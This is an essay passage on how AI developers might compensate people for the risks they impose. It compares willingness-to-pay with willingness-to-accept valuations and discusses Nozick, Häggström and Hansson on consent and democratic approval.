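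A world without the imposed risk is still the better baseline for compensation. That world doesn't have to be achievable now, since a court compares a blinded man's condition with what it would have been if he could see, even when no surgeon can restore his sight. The comparison should also treat developers as a group. Otherwise each company could say that its rivals would have created the same danger anyway, and nobody would owe anything for a risk that everyone bears.

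This baseline excludes AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so a developer could argue that better medicine is part of the compensation. That is reasonable for a patient whom AI cures, but less so for someone who gets a chatbot she never wanted, because a debtor can't normally settle a debt with whatever goods he chooses. An official should therefore count benefits at their value to the person who receives them.

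### The case for WTP

Defenders of WTP can say that researchers know more about it than about WTA, because people have practice paying for things and can't credibly offer more than they own. This is a good reason to trust WTP estimates, but a weaker reason to base compensation on them, because even a precise estimate of what people would pay may be far from what they are owed.

WTA answers may also contain more error than WTP answers, but WTP answers are biased too. Guria and colleagues note that some people name a low WTP because they think they already pay enough tax. An analyst should correct both measures instead of assuming that the lower one is sound.

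A finite budget is a more serious problem. Guria and colleagues imagine a safety project that would cost $80 million and prevent 30 deaths, but that a government has no money left to fund. It could raise the $80 million by abolishing an existing safety rule, which would cause 10 extra deaths. If it values each of those deaths at a WTP-based $4 million, the total is $40 million, so it abolishes the rule and funds the project. If it uses a WTA-based $10 million instead, the total is $100 million, so it keeps the rule and 20 more people die overall.

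Another of their examples involves a scheme that diverts traffic from one area to another at a cost of $50 million. It prevents 50 deaths in the first area and causes 25 in the second. With the same two values, the benefit is $200 million but the total cost is $300 million, so the government rejects a scheme that would have saved a net 25 lives.

Both examples are about whether to approve a project. A government could approve the diversion because it saves lives and still pay residents of the second area their WTA, although it would have to admit that the project fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The examples apply less directly to AI companies, whose compensation payments would come mainly from investors and customers rather than from a budget for saving lives. If the payments delayed a product that would save many lives, the objection would apply again.

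Defenders of WTP worry most about people who would refuse any sum. If everyone had to accept a payment before a project could start, one refusal in a city of a million could stop a hospital as easily as a chemical works. But a duty to pay compensation doesn't have to include this veto. The state can let the project proceed and require the company to pay, so that a refusal affects how much the company owes but not whether it may begin. Officials would still have to choose a figure for people who have no finite price, and those people would consider any figure too low.

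WTP is limited by wealth, so a developer who paid each person's WTP would pay the poorest people least for the same danger. Using one VSL for everyone would avoid this, but basing compensation on WTP would still treat the developer as entitled to impose the risk. If people have a right to refuse the risk, this ignores the right for which they should be compensated.

### What governments do

Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, generally favours WTP, partly because it is easier to measure. It also says that WTA can be a valid measure and that the two can differ widely even when income effects are small. The office replaced the circular in November 2023 with a revision best known for changing discount rates and the treatment of rich and poor. In January 2025 an executive order directed the office to revoke that revision and reinstate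 the 2003 text.

New Zealand has based its value for preventing a road death on WTP since 1991. When Guria and colleagues published their survey in 2005, officials were considering a separate, much higher value for projects that increase risk. Guria and his co-authors agreed that WTA is the appropriate measure for such projects in principle, but they wanted more thought about the consequences before anyone applied the higher value widely.

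These rules help officials decide whether a regulation or road is worth its cost, and most of the projects they cover are meant to make people safer. They weren't written to determine what a company owes the people it endangers, so citing them as a precedent for paying WTP to people exposed to AI would misapply them.

### Which causes of the gap should raise the payment?

Someone who accepts the entitlement argument may still not want to pay the whole difference between WTA and WTP. Guria and colleagues think there is a good initial case for using separate values if the gap comes from a lack of good substitutes or from loss aversion, but that surveys should be improved if it comes from confused answers. They find it unclear what policymakers should do if people have no settled preferences about risk at all.

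A poor person should not receive less for bearing a risk, because poverty doesn't make the danger smaller. But paying everyone their individual WTA could give a rich person more for the same risk because each dollar matters less to him. A uniform payment, high enough to compensate people of ordinary wealth, would be fairer. For risks such as 1 in 10,000, the income effect is too small for this to matter much.

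A lack of substitutes should raise the payment, since a person needs more money when money does less to make up for her loss. The best objection is that more cash might be wasted if it can't buy what she has lost. That is a reason to also offer other help, such as better medical care or stronger protection from other dangers, but it doesn't reduce what the developer owes.

Loss aversion is harder to judge. If a loss of safety really troubles someone twice as much as an equal gain would please her, then a payment that ignores this leaves her worse off. But the feeling may not last. As Guria and colleagues explain, once people get used to a new situation, they may judge later changes against it. The villager might demand $3,000 before the works opens and hardly think about the danger two years later. However, getting used to the danger doesn't make it less likely to kill her, and a company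 shouldn't profit because she has resigned herself to it.

One way to decide is to show the person exposed to the risk both her WTA and her WTP and ask whether she stands by them. If she says she would really need $3,000 because a loss of safety matters more to her than an equal gain, the payment should reflect that. If the difference embarrasses her and she lowers her WTA to $1,500, the payment should reflect the lower figure. People may change their answers to please an interviewer, but this test relies more on her judgement than a fixed rule for discounting losses would.

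A cautious person who thinks a risk could be worth anything from $500 to $4,000 to her asks for $4,000. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is $2,250, so giving everyone the top of their range would overcompensate people overall. But she can't undo her exposure if she later decides that $2,250 was too little, and the developer imposed the risk on her. The case for paying near the top is strongest when the developer could have reduced her uncertainty by publishing what it knew about the danger but chose not to.

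Survey errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, should not raise the payment. The company and the residents would each have a strong incentive to dispute which high answers are mistakes, so an independent body should make the corrections. It should look for errors that lower WTA as carefully as for errors that raise it.

People disagree most about whether compensation should cover moral objections to an imposed risk. If being endangered without consent is part of what makes a person worse off, leaving these objections out means that a developer pays no more for ignoring people than for asking them. But many who object don't want money for the wrong, and the Swiss nuclear waste surveys suggest that an offer can even put off people who would have agreed without one. Objections also don't necessarily shrink with the danger, so a company might owe someone thousands of dollars for a risk of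 1 in a billion. It makes more sense to give people a say than to pay them for not having one. A developer that refuses to give them a say should pay extra, because otherwise it would save money by leaving them out.

### Payments between WTP and WTA

A corrected WTA would keep the parts of the gap between WTA and WTP that deserve weight and remove the rest. In an invented example, a resident's WTP is $1,000 and her WTA is $4,000. If careful follow-up questions show that $800 of the difference comes from misunderstanding, the corrected figure is $3,200. If another $1,000 reflects her objection to having no say, and she then gets a vote, the figure falls to $2,200. The weakness of the proposal is that no study has divided the gap this way for a risk of death, so an official who tried it today would have to guess at most of the deductions.

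A legislature might instead require payment of WTP plus a fixed premium, such as twice the average WTP for everyone, or $2,000 here. Nobody could raise her own payment by exaggerating, and companies would know their costs in advance. A factor of two roughly matches the gap for money lotteries, but the careful safety surveys would support a factor of four or more.

A fixed premium would pay some people too much and others too little, because WTP may be a poor guide to an individual's WTA. It is still the more practical of the two proposals at present, provided officials describe it as a rule of thumb and raise it if better evidence supports a higher factor.

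Neither proposal lets people refuse the risk. In 1970, New York's highest court allowed a cement plant whose dirt and noise had harmed its neighbours to keep operating as long as it paid them permanent damages. Hoffman and Spitzer discuss how courts in such cases choose between ordering a polluter to stop and awarding money. An order to stop lets the neighbours sell their rights at a price they accept, or refuse to sell. Damages let the polluter buy those rights at a price the court sets. WTP plus a premium works like damages, so it needs a separate procedure for deciding whether the risk should go ahead.

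### Can payment replace consent?

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why people shouldn't be free to violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers was that this would make people afraid. If anyone could break your arm and then pay you for it, you would worry about it even if nobody did, and paying only the people whose arms were broken would not compensate everyone else for their fear. Paying everyone exposed to a risk, before anyone is harmed, answers part of this argument, but it doesn't help people who fear the next risk, which someone may impose just as freely.

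Nozick's other answer concerns how the profit is divided. Suppose an AI project would earn a company $10,000 for each person it endangers, and one of them has a WTA of $3,000. If the company pays her $3,000, she is no better off than before and it keeps $7,000. If it had to get her agreement, she could ask for a share of the profit, and they might settle on $6,500. Paying her only her WTA therefore gives her less than she could have expected from bargaining freely. This undermines the idea that WTA is too generous to people exposed without their consent, at least when the project is very profitable.

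Nozick recognised that nobody can bargain in advance with every person a risky act might harm, but he did not conclude that all risky acts should be illegal. He also thought that a society that forbids someone a common but dangerous activity may owe that person compensation, for example when it stops someone with epilepsy from driving. So his arguments give reasons to prefer agreement, but they don't show how to get it from millions of people.

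Häggström finds it plausible at first that an AI company shouldn't risk his life without his informed consent, the standard doctors follow with their patients. But he cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person can veto a project, almost no project that affects many people can go ahead. If they can't, Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" is inappropriate, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström adds that individual vetoes would have halted the technological progress behind much of today's wealth.

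He concludes that medical consent is the wrong model for technology on this scale and wants democratic consent from the population as a whole instead. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. His argument extends beyond the risk of extinction. Even if the companies succeed, he expects them to transform work and the rest of society, and he thinks doing this without clear democratic approval would wrong everyone.

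Majority approval is a reasonable way out of Hansson's dilemma, but it gives up on individual consent, because someone who votes against the project and loses hasn't agreed to the risk. Democracies often override minorities, on taxes and roads for instance, and most people accept this when the procedure is fair and they can win a later vote. People killed by the project can't win a later vote, so a majority needs better reasons to approve a risk of extinction than to approve a road.

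Any vote also requires a decision about who may vote. In the Swiss case, the village that would have hosted the nuclear waste approved it and the canton rejected it, so the result depended on where officials drew the boundary. Americans make up about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill. If they elected a government that promised to let AI companies continue, the election would give the companies democratic approval in the United States but not consent from anyone in India or Brazil. A treaty among many governments would cover more people, although some of those governments don't represent their own citizens.

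Compensation would still be needed after a fair vote. When the US government takes land for a public purpose, it needs legal authority, and the Constitution also requires it to pay the owner. The owner usually gets the market price, even if she would have refused it, which is a precedent for combining a public decision with a payment below WTA. But land has a market price because other people willingly sell similar land. There is no such market for a 1% risk of human extinction, so officials would have to base the payment on surveys.
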